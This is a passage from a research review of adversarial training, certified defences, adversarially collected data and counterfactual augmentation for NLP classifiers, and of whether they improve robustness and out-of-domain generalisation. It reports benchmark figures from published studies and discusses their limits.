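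A2T looks better than just adding more training data. Yoo and Qi generated about the same number of extra examples by translating texts into German and back, which raised out-of-domain accuracy in only two of the eight cases.

A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases. It lowered out-of-domain accuracy in seven of them, and the average drop across all eight was 2.1 points. Yoo and Qi blame the replacement words, which can change the meaning of a sentence, as when BAE replaced "powerful" with "short". If the training program keeps the label "positive" for the altered review, the model learns from a wrong label. The largest drops in clean accuracy, of 2.4 and 3.0 points, were on SNLI, where changing a word is especially likely to change the correct label.

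Bad replacements also distort the measurement of robustness. Before any adversarial training, the A2T attack succeeded less often on IMDB against RoBERTa (34.3%) than against BERT (42.9%), but the A2T-MLM attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa (81.5%) than against BERT (76.6%). Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa, the more accurate model, was better at detecting when a replacement had changed the meaning, and that the attack counted the resulting changes in prediction as errors. Some of the protection that A2T-MLM training gives against attacks like BAE may therefore be excessive stability, the problem Chen and colleagues found with antonyms.

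Training on synonym substitutions may also reduce accuracy on new data. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, retested A2T on BERT with Yelp as the new domain. A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp from 91.2% to 90.0% for models trained on IMDB and from 87.1% to 83.6% for models trained on MR. Clean accuracy fell too. They suggest that even A2T's altered texts sometimes have the wrong label. Yoo and Qi also found that A2T hurt BERT in the move from MR to Yelp, but they found a gain of 0.4 points in the move from IMDB. These changes are too small and inconsistent to establish that A2T helps on new domains.

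### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Another family of methods avoids the search for words altogether. FreeLB, SMART and ALUM add a small vector $\delta$ to the embeddings $X$ of a text and use gradients to find the most harmful one within a distance $\epsilon$. The basic form is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),y)\right]$$

FreeLB takes several gradient steps to find $\delta$ and trains on the perturbed inputs along the way. SMART penalises the model for changing its output near a training text, regardless of the label. ALUM can also add perturbations during pretraining. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced ALUM, notes that earlier work had often found a conflict between robustness and generalisation.

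These methods are much cheaper than word substitution. When Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB, ordinary training took 79 minutes, a basic embedding method called PGD-AT took 158, and even the supposedly cheap A2T took 1,600. PGD-AT also gave the better results on clean and new data:

| Training | Clean, IMDB | IMDB to Yelp | Clean, MR | MR to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
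| A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PGD-AT | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% |

PGD-AT did best on new data but was one of the worst methods under attack, giving almost no protection against word substitution. It raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 94.7%. The average success rate of four attacks rose from 63.8% to 66.2% on IMDB and fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on MR. A second embedding method, which penalises changes in output much as SMART does, helped when models trained on IMDB were tested on Yelp, but lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 81.8% when they were trained on MR.

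The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that FreeLB improves generalisation in most scenarios. A model that generalises better may still be vulnerable to synonym swaps, because a real synonym may lie well outside the distance allowed in training. Altinisik and colleagues, for example, limited that distance to 0.003.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that FreeLB gives much more protection when the perturbation can go further during training. They trained BERT on AG News with FreeLB and attacked it with TextFooler. Raising the limit on the perturbation from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 30.5% to 45.8% and reduced clean accuracy from 95.4% to 94.9%. When they removed the limit and varied the number of gradient steps, which also controls how far the perturbation can go, clean accuracy peaked at five steps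 and accuracy under attack at 30. A developer who tuned FreeLB for clean accuracy would therefore use far fewer steps than the best protection requires.

### Guarantees over a list of words

Adversarial training cannot rule out harmful variants that its search missed, whereas certified defences calculate a limit on the damage that any combination of listed substitutions can do.

Jia and colleagues use interval bounds. For each word in the text, they draw a box around the embeddings of the word and all its listed substitutes, then calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could produce from those boxes. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case within the final range, no combination of listed substitutes can make the model misclassify the text.

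Suppose that "superb" has the embedding (0.9, 0.4), its only substitute "splendid" has (0.7, 0.2), and a classifier outputs "positive" if twice the first number minus the second is above zero. The two words score 1.4 and 1.2. The box around their embeddings covers first numbers from 0.7 to 0.9 and second numbers from 0.2 to 0.4, so the calculated range of scores is 1.0 to 1.6. The whole range is above zero, which proves that the substitution cannot change the label. The range is wider than necessary because the box also contains combinations that match neither word, such as (0.7, 0.4), and this extra width tends to grow with every layer.

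The bounds for ordinary models are so wide that hardly anything can be proved from them, so Jia and colleagues add the worst-case loss given by the bounds to the training objective. On IMDB, the genetic attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time, to 7.9%. Accuracy under attack was 35.2% after training on random substitutions and 75.0% after training with interval bounds. The model trained with interval bounds was provably correct on every listed variant of 74.2% of the reviews, so the attack had found nearly all of its errors.

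Training against word changes lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for a simple model on SNLI. The IMDB model scored only 86% on its own training reviews, so it fit even its training data poorly, and a larger network did not help. A simpler guarantee, treating all linked synonyms as one word, would have been worse because chains of neighbours would have merged 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

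Interval bounds also become too loose for a network as deep as BERT, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022). Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the model's predictions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words in a text with related ones, classifies many such versions and returns the most common label.

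The guarantee depends on how similar the random versions of the original and attacked texts are. Let $P_w$ be the set of words that can randomly replace $w$, and let $q_w$ be the smallest share of $P_w$ that also belongs to the set of any synonym of $w$. If an attacker may replace every word of a text, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

$$1-\prod_{w\in x} q_w$$

The winning label is safe if its lead is more than twice this limit. If three words have $q_w=0.95$ and the rest have $q_w=1$, the limit is about 14 percentage points, so the winner needs a lead of about 29. With 100 such words, the limit would be over 99 points and no lead would be enough. SAFER works on long reviews because words in small groups of linked synonyms share the same replacement set, which makes $q_w=1$.

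Larger replacement sets therefore make proofs easier, but they also distort the text more. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy when each set held up to 20 words. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with up to 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%. With BERT, their method, SAFER, certified 87.35% of reviews. Since certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, smoothing lowered clean accuracy by at most about four points from the ordinary model's 91%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a steeper trade-off in its own experiments, where SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

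SAFER's guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the votes come from a random sample. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested their models on another domain.

### When the attacker uses a different list

Li, Xu and colleagues compared defences without giving them the attacker's synonym list. They gave every attack the same query limit and, on IMDB, let it change at most 10% of the words. All the models in the table are versions of BERT trained on IMDB, and the last three columns give accuracy under attack. FreeLB++ is their version of FreeLB, with more steps and no distance limit. RanMASK is a smoothing method that hides random words instead of replacing them.

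| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Added adversarial examples | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best here, with no loss of clean accuracy, although it was not trained on any of these attacks. On AG News it again did best against TextFooler and TextBugger, but against BERT-Attack it scored 41.8%, below RanMASK (49.5%) and the original FreeLB (43.9%). By contrast, Altinisik and colleagues found that embedding training, which FreeLB++ also uses, gave poor protection, probably in part because they allowed much smaller perturbations.

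Defences built around a synonym list work much less well when the attacker uses a different list. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 46.6% when it shared the attacker's list and 31.8% when it did not. Accuracy fell from 39.0% to 28.2% for ASCC, which trains on the whole region of embedding space between a word and its synonyms. The lower figures are the relevant ones because real attackers choose their own words.

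Smoothing can also look stronger than it is. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 78.6% when it outputs the share of votes for each label, but 31.8% when it averages the underlying scores. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so a single substitution seldom changes them and the attacker gets little guidance. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing with averaged scores. An attack that needs only labels might do better against the votes.

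None of these comparisons isolates the effect of switching from word changes to letter changes. In their tests, TextBugger used synonyms, and all of Yoo and Qi's attacks replace whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model against letter changes, using a fast search, but Jia and colleagues point out that a slower search could still fool it. Training against one kind of edit may give little protection against another, just as Jia and Liang's retrained system failed when they moved the distracting sentence.

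### What newer defences call generalisation

Li, Xu and colleagues state that clean accuracy measures "generalization ability". Many papers on defences use the word this way, so a paper that claims to improve both robustness and generalisation may not include tests on data from a new source.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), for example, train a model to keep the limits in its growth bound matrix $\mathcal M$ small. "Generalization" in their title refers to clean text. For a convolutional network on IMDB, clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.2%, and accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 0.6% to 76.3%. Interval-bound training had almost the same accuracy under attack (75.9%) but only 81.7% on clean text. TextFooler lowered their BERT model's accuracy only to 90.6%. These are strong results against existing attacks, but the main experiments don't test the models on another domain.

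Their claim of 84.3% "certified" accuracy on IMDB should also be read with caution. It equals the model's accuracy under the PSO attack, and surviving one attack does not prove that every substitution is harmless. *S-GBT*, the 2026 successor, reports 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, where the earlier convolutional network had only 72.8% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same examples, so either the new model is far more accurate or the two papers' figures measure different things.

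If $\mathcal T_{ijk}$ is *S-GBT*'s limit on how quickly the gradients change for output $i$ and inputs $j$ and $k$, the paper bounds the change in output $i$ by

$$\sum_j \mathcal M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The first sum is already a valid bound, because $\mathcal M$ covers the slope at every point. Adding a second term that is never negative cannot tighten it. Any improvement must come from how the extra penalty changes the model during training.

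*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to prompted language models. It first uses a model to cut a text to its most important words, then creates 1,000 versions with synonyms, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote on the label. With GPT-3.5, it guaranteed the label against an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 3.51 on AG News. The guarantee applies to the shortened text, so it does not cover edits that change which words the first step keeps.

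*CluCERT* is one of the few defences here tested against typos. On SST-2, DeepWordBug attacks on the language model Vicuna succeeded 31.2% of the time with *CluCERT* and 47.4% with RanMASK. Synonym-based smoothing thus protected better against letter edits than hiding words did. The paper cites its results across datasets and attacks as evidence of "generalizability", but it does not train on one domain and test on another.

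Two other methods from 2025 were tested on new domains. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to generate extra training examples that reduce the classifier's reliance on shortcuts, and reports better accuracy when a sentiment classifier is transferred between SST-2, IMDB and food reviews. It does not search for a model's errors, so it is not adversarial training. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) is closer to adversarial training because it trains a detector of AI-written text on changing perturbations. The detector's average accuracy was 86.1% on seven unseen combinations of text source and text generator, at least 5.55% better than the other detectors tested. Those detectors differ from it in more than the perturbations, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

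## Does training on examples written to fool a model help elsewhere?

Most of the defences in the previous section train on small edits that a program makes. People who set out to fool a model can also use arithmetic, background knowledge or an unusual turn of phrase, so their examples might teach a classifier more. Researchers call these examples adversarially collected data, because people write them while watching the model's answers. Training on them usually helps with other examples written to fool a model. It has mostly made little difference on ordinary text from other sources, and it usually lowered scores there in a large randomised experiment.

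### What Adversarial NLI added

Nie and colleagues had workers write hypotheses to fool BERT and then RoBERTa, and used the resulting dataset, ANLI, to train new models. RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the three ANLI test sets combined when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and 53.7% when ANLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER were added to its training data.

Nie and colleagues also reported record scores on ordinary tests. RoBERTa trained with the first two rounds of ANLI reached 92.9% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI, where the best published results had been 91.6% and 90.2%. But their RoBERTa model trained without adversarial data already scored 92.6% and 90.8%, so ANLI can explain only 0.3 points of the improvement on SNLI and 0.2 on MultiNLI. For BERT, adding all three rounds lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 86.7% to 85.6%.

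Adding ANLI also gives a model more training data, so Nie and colleagues kept the amount constant by replacing part of the ordinary data with the same number of adversarial examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 9 to 28 points on ANLI's development sets. On SNLI and MultiNLI, it changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

Nie and colleagues found clearer benefits on two of the NLI "stress tests", which are sets of automatically generated sentence pairs, each set targeting one weakness. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and its accuracy on antonyms by four to five points. RoBERTa's scores on negation and word overlap changed by at most 0.6 points, and the word-overlap scores fell, although Nie and colleagues list both among the tests where ANLI is especially useful. The large gain on numerical reasoning makes sense, because ANLI's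 first-round writers often relied on numbers and dates.

Even with equal amounts of data, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of trying to fool a model. ANLI's passages are longer than SNLI's image captions and come from different sources. Its writers also earned a bonus for fooling the model, which may have made them work harder. A fair test would have workers from one pool write about the same passages, with and without a model to fool.

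### A randomised experiment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran such a test on extractive question answering instead of classification, at a cost of about $50,000. Workers wrote questions about 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The researchers randomly assigned the 741 question writers to three groups. The first group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, and the third wrote questions without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question their model got wrong.

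The researchers then built three training sets, each with about 11,300 questions on the same passages. For each passage, the first set contained whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT. The second contained the same number picked at random from those five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained the same number picked at random from the questions that the group without a model wrote about that passage. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

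They tested the models on three older sets of adversarial questions, which people had written to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an earlier model, BiDAF, and on 12 datasets from other domains, such as news, biomedicine and school textbooks. The table gives exact-match scores (the percentage of answers that match the correct one word for word), averaged over the individual datasets.

| Model | Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
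|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Random adversarial | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Standard | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Random adversarial | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled BERT | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | Random adversarial | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 20.6 | 35.9 |

RoBERTa improved most on the adversarial tests. Training it on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on standard questions, raised its score by 9.1 points on the test written against RoBERTa, 10.2 on the one written against BERT and 6.3 on the one written against BiDAF. For BERT and ELECTRA, only training on the random adversarial questions raised the average score.

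Every model had its highest average score on the 12 other datasets after training on standard questions. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 after training on standard questions than after training on adversarial ones. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on the ones that had fooled it.

The main exception was DROP, an adversarially collected dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on random adversarial questions, compared with 24.4 after training on standard ones. ELECTRA gained 3.6 points, while BERT's score hardly changed. Numbers also featured in 18 of a sample of 100 random adversarial questions from the new experiment, compared with seven of 100 standard ones. As with ANLI, the clearest gain was in a skill that the question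 writers had tested heavily.

### Keeping the failed attempts

The questions that fooled BERT made worse training data than random questions from the same workers, for all three models on all 12 other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

One likely reason is that keeping only the questions that fooled the model makes the data less varied. Among 1,130 standard questions set aside for development, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few questions about dates made it into the last group. A model trained on that group sees fewer examples of a kind of question that is common elsewhere.

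Bad questions may also contribute. If a worker marks the wrong answer as correct, the model's correct answer counts as a mistake, so selecting apparent mistakes also selects bad labels. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. One published question from the BERT-fooling set, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", asks two things at once. Nie and colleagues had found that examples that fooled the model were much more useful than the rest, but other people had confirmed the labels of those examples. Nie's team also seems to have tested this on ANLI's own development sets, which contain only examples confirmed to have fooled the model.

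A developer would usually add adversarial data to an existing training set. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 ordinary questions from the Natural Questions dataset averaged 46.6 on the 12 other datasets and 26.7 on the adversarial tests. The next table shows the results of adding each new set to those questions.

| Added to RoBERTa's training data | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
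| Nothing | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Random adversarial questions | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Standard questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Adding only the questions that fooled the model lowered RoBERTa's average score on other domains by 4.4 points, even though its training data still included all the original questions. Adding a random sample of the adversarial questions, including failed attempts, gave the same gain on the adversarial tests without that loss. A developer who pays people to fool a model should therefore keep the attempts that failed.

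Training RoBERTa on the questions written to fool ELECTRA produced a similar but weaker pattern. ELECTRA did no better on the adversarial tests after training on these questions than after training on standard ones.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised experiment collected its data in one round, against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. If the model improves after each round, workers have to keep finding new weaknesses, and their examples might eventually cover most of what the task requires.

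To make many rounds affordable, the researchers limited NLI to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed and not entailed. Workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs under one of three conditions. Some wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and some tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round. Each condition ran for 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses. At least three other people checked each label, and about 7,000 hypotheses per condition remained.

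For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. They aimed for a wide range of difficult reasoning and discarded 21 hypotheses that too few crowd workers labelled correctly. RoBERTa trained on data from the retrained-model condition scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on standard data, which implies that the standard version scored about 79%.

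Standard data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off with standard data and kept improving with adversarial data. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues still consider it better value in the long run, because adding more standard examples had almost stopped helping.

The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied. With equal numbers of examples, the data from the retrained-model condition had 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the standard data. Its hypotheses averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on this data and 75.4% on the standard data, so the adversarial hypotheses contained fewer clues to the label on their own.

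The benefit also extended to ALBERT, a different kind of model from the one workers had tried to fool. It scored 83.1% on the expert test after training on the standard data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the retrained one.

The advantage disappeared on text about anything other than the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tested the final RoBERTa models on HANS and on the part of MultiNLI whose genres are absent from its training data. They describe the accuracy of all three models as "comparable" with one another and with the model they started from. They give no figures, so the models may have differed slightly. MultiNLI also left little room for improvement, because every model had already trained on its training pairs.

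### What each test samples

The two experiments appear to conflict on whether training on adversarial data helps with ordinary examples, in large part because their tests differ in where the passages came from and why people wrote the examples.

| Test | Passages | Written to fool a model? | Result of adversarial data, compared with standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adversarial question sets | New | Yes | Much better for RoBERTa, mixed for BERT and ELECTRA |
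| DROP | New | Yes | Better for RoBERTa and ELECTRA |
| Eleven other question sets | Mostly new | No | Usually worse |
| Expert NLI test | The same ten | No | 26% fewer errors |
| HANS and MultiNLI | New | No | No clear difference |

The expert test measures how well a model handles new hypotheses about paragraphs it has trained on around 700 times each. The 12 question-answering datasets mostly have new passages, and many also have a different style of question. The expert test therefore draws on a distribution $Q$ close to the training data, while the question-answering datasets draw on more distant ones. Adversarial data helped on the nearby distribution but did not clearly help on the distant ones, unless the test was itself adversarial.

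The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation. Wallace and colleagues also found that adversarial data had a significant advantage over standard data when workers faced a model that never changed, and the model in the randomised experiment didn't change either. The density of the data may matter more. The randomised experiment had only about three training questions per passage, too few to cover most of what someone could ask about it.

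Wallace and colleagues intended their ten paragraphs as a small-scale model of a much larger project. If people wrote adversarial examples about many thousands of varied passages over many rounds, the data might cover the task as well as theirs covered the ten paragraphs. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test it. The evidence for collecting adversarial data is stronger for a developer whose texts all resemble the training passages than for one who expects texts from a new source.

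### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model can fail an adversarial test because it cannot do what the test requires or because its training data included nothing similar. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell these causes apart. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it further on a small number of examples from the adversarial test's training portion, and then retest it on both the ordinary and adversarial tests.

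If $o$ is the model's original accuracy on the ordinary test, and $c$ and $c'$ are its accuracies on the adversarial test before and after the extra training, then the share of the gap that closes is

$$\frac{c'-c}{o-c}$$

A model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and improves from 50% to 77% on the adversarial one has closed 90% of the gap. Researchers also have to measure the ordinary score again, because the extra training can lower it. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

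| Adversarial test | Ordinary test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | No change | The original training data lacked variety |
| No change | No change | The model cannot learn what the test requires |
| Any result | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has shortcuts that the other lacks |

They found all three. One stress test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true", which contains a word that models associate with contradiction. After training on 100 examples, an NLI model called ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its performance on MultiNLI and on each of these tests, and its MultiNLI performance changed little. Extra training barely helped with spelling errors, even for a version of ESIM that reads individual letters. It also didn't close the gap on pairs with very long premises, but for ESIM that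 gap started at only 2.5 points.

The third outcome occurred with numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the gap after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. Because 100 examples are too few to learn arithmetic from, Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the test. About 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labelled "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. These shortcuts are also a reason to be cautious about the gain that training on ANLI produced on the same test, since Nie and colleagues tuned their models on the stress tests' development sets.

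Jia and Liang's distracting sentences also produced the third outcome. After training on 400 examples, the question-answering model BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. The distracting sentence always came last, so BiDAF probably learned to ignore the last sentence, as Jia and Liang's retrained system apparently had.

The method can therefore show that a test is easy to learn, but not that a model has learned the skill the test is named after. A model can close the gap on examples containing "and true is true" by ignoring those four words. If nearly every adversarial example has the same label, as in the antonym stress test, the model can succeed by always giving that label. The diagnosis that a model is weak also applies only to models of that time, since all the models in the study were older than BERT.

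*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to a stronger model, RoBERTa, on a version of NLI whose premises are tables, and found the same conflict. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered examples but reduced it on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses inoculation to improve question-answering models rather than diagnose them, and tries to address the risk that a model overfits to quirks of the adversarial set.

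### Edits that reverse the label

Researchers can also ask people to change an example just enough to change its correct label, instead of asking them to fool a model. The resulting counterfactually augmented data resembles a contrast set but is used for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers do this for film reviews and SNLI pairs. One worker changed a review's description of a thriller from "fascinating" and "captivating" to "expected" and "mind numbing". Another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

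The method aims to remove shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Workers had no reason to change such words when they edited a review to reverse its verdict, so the words appeared in both the positive and negative versions. They therefore no longer predicted the label, and a simple classifier trained on both versions did not rely on them.

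Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained five kinds of classifier on 1,700 reviews plus their edited versions, and separately on 3,400 ordinary reviews. They then tested the classifiers on data from three other sources. Training on the collection with edited reviews gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

| Test data | Ordinary reviews | Original and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
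| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 85.3% | 89.4% |

This result is the best evidence in this section that the benefit carries over to ordinary text from new sources. A held-out test would not have shown it, because BERT's accuracy fell on the original kind of review. For NLI, the researchers tested only on original and edited SNLI pairs. Training on the edits again raised accuracy on edited pairs and slightly lowered it on original ones.

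In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and edited NLI pairs with RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The first model did no better on MultiNLI. It did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits helped somewhat as extra data, but ordinary pairs helped just as much.

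Models trained on the edited data did worse on the stress test that adds "and false is not true" than models trained on only the 1,700 original pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that workers often added negations to create contradictions, and that this strengthened an existing shortcut. The edited collection also had less variety, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.

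### What the edits leave out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that the method can fail because it removes every unedited clue, including the useful ones. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to create a contradiction. The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. A model can learn from this that numbers don't matter, and will then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

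Their toy model makes this precise. Each text has genuine features, which always predict the label, and spurious ones, which predict it only in the training data. The two groups are equally informative, and each has a mean of squared length 1 and noise of variance 1. Workers' edits reverse a share $a$ of the genuine signal and leave the rest of the text alone. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and that of an ideal model that uses only the genuine features, on data where the spurious ones have become useless. Without edits, this error is $1/6$. With them, it is

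$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

If the edits cover all of the genuine signal, the error is zero. If they cover a fifth of it, the error is $1/3$, twice as high as without edits. By this formula, edits help once they cover more than half of the signal. Joshi and He put the threshold higher, at about 0.77, but by either threshold, editing a small part of the signal is worse than editing none.

They found the same effect with real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them original and half edited. When the training edits only inserted words, accuracy on other insertions was 79.3%, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary SNLI data. But accuracy on edits that changed a negation was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. Including more types of edit, with the total still at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on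 MultiNLI.

The benefit depends on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on the edited SNLI data did better on MultiNLI than models trained on ordinary data. With more examples, ordinary data worked better, probably because it was more varied and kept introducing new clues, while workers kept making similar edits.

A stronger model benefited less from training on edited data. Training on edited instead of ordinary SNLI data changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that better pretraining already lets a model learn from the few useful examples in ordinary data. If so, BERT's gains on sentiment are a poor guide to what a large current model would gain.

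The edits may have worked better for sentiment because a film review gives workers more to change. Reversing the verdict of a long review usually means altering several opinions, whereas changing one word can reverse an NLI label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), which tested looser edits, fits this explanation. It used a language model to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment and let the model change much more of the text. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment accuracy on both familiar and new domains, and in some settings it helped more than training on the edits people had made by hand.

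## Do models that withstand attacks also do better on new domains?

Researchers can also compare many finished models to see whether robustness and generalisation are linked. If models with high accuracy under attack tend to have high out-of-domain accuracy, a developer can use one to predict the other. The correlation would not prove that improving one improves the other, because better pretraining or a larger model might raise both. The table uses four invented classifiers to show how a shared cause could produce the correlation.

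| Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 10% | 70% |
| Small, adversarial training | 30% | 69% |
| Large, ordinary training | 40% | 85% |
| Large, adversarial training | 60% | 84% |

The two columns are strongly correlated (0.79), but the correlation comes from the difference between small and large models. Adversarial training lowered out-of-domain accuracy by a point at both sizes, so the correlation is not evidence that adversarial training helps on new domains.

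### Five ways to train the same model

A better test is to keep the model the same and change only how it is trained. Gokhale and colleagues did this with methods meant to improve generalisation, and also measured robustness. For NLI, they compared RoBERTa trained on SNLI in the ordinary way with four alternatives: adding MultiNLI to the training data, adding randomly edited copies of the SNLI examples, using a debiasing method that discourages reliance on known shortcuts, and using AFLite to discard the easiest 90% of the examples.

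To measure robustness, the researchers made six kinds of edit to the SNLI test set, such as swapping letters and replacing words with synonyms, and checked each model's accuracy on the edited text. They also ran the BAE attack and counted the queries it needed to fool each model.

| Training (NLI) | Clean accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Accuracy on altered text | Queries for BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
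| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.74% | 79.65% | 53.6 |
| Extra dataset | 87.8% | 63.30% | 80.00% | 54.4 |
| Edited copies | 87.2% | 63.14% | 79.97% | 55.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.37% | 80.07% | 54.8 |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.75% | 64.25% | 51.1 |

Filtering gave the best out-of-domain accuracy and by far the worst accuracy on altered text. Based on the detailed scores, this seems to reflect something narrower than a conflict between generalisation and robustness.

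The out-of-domain average covers ten sets of challenge examples, three of them from HANS, not ordinary text from new sources. Filtering out easy examples raised the three HANS scores by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points. The other seven scores fell by half a point in total, so the whole gain came from HANS. Filtering apparently made the model rely less on the word-overlap shortcut without making it better at NLI in general.

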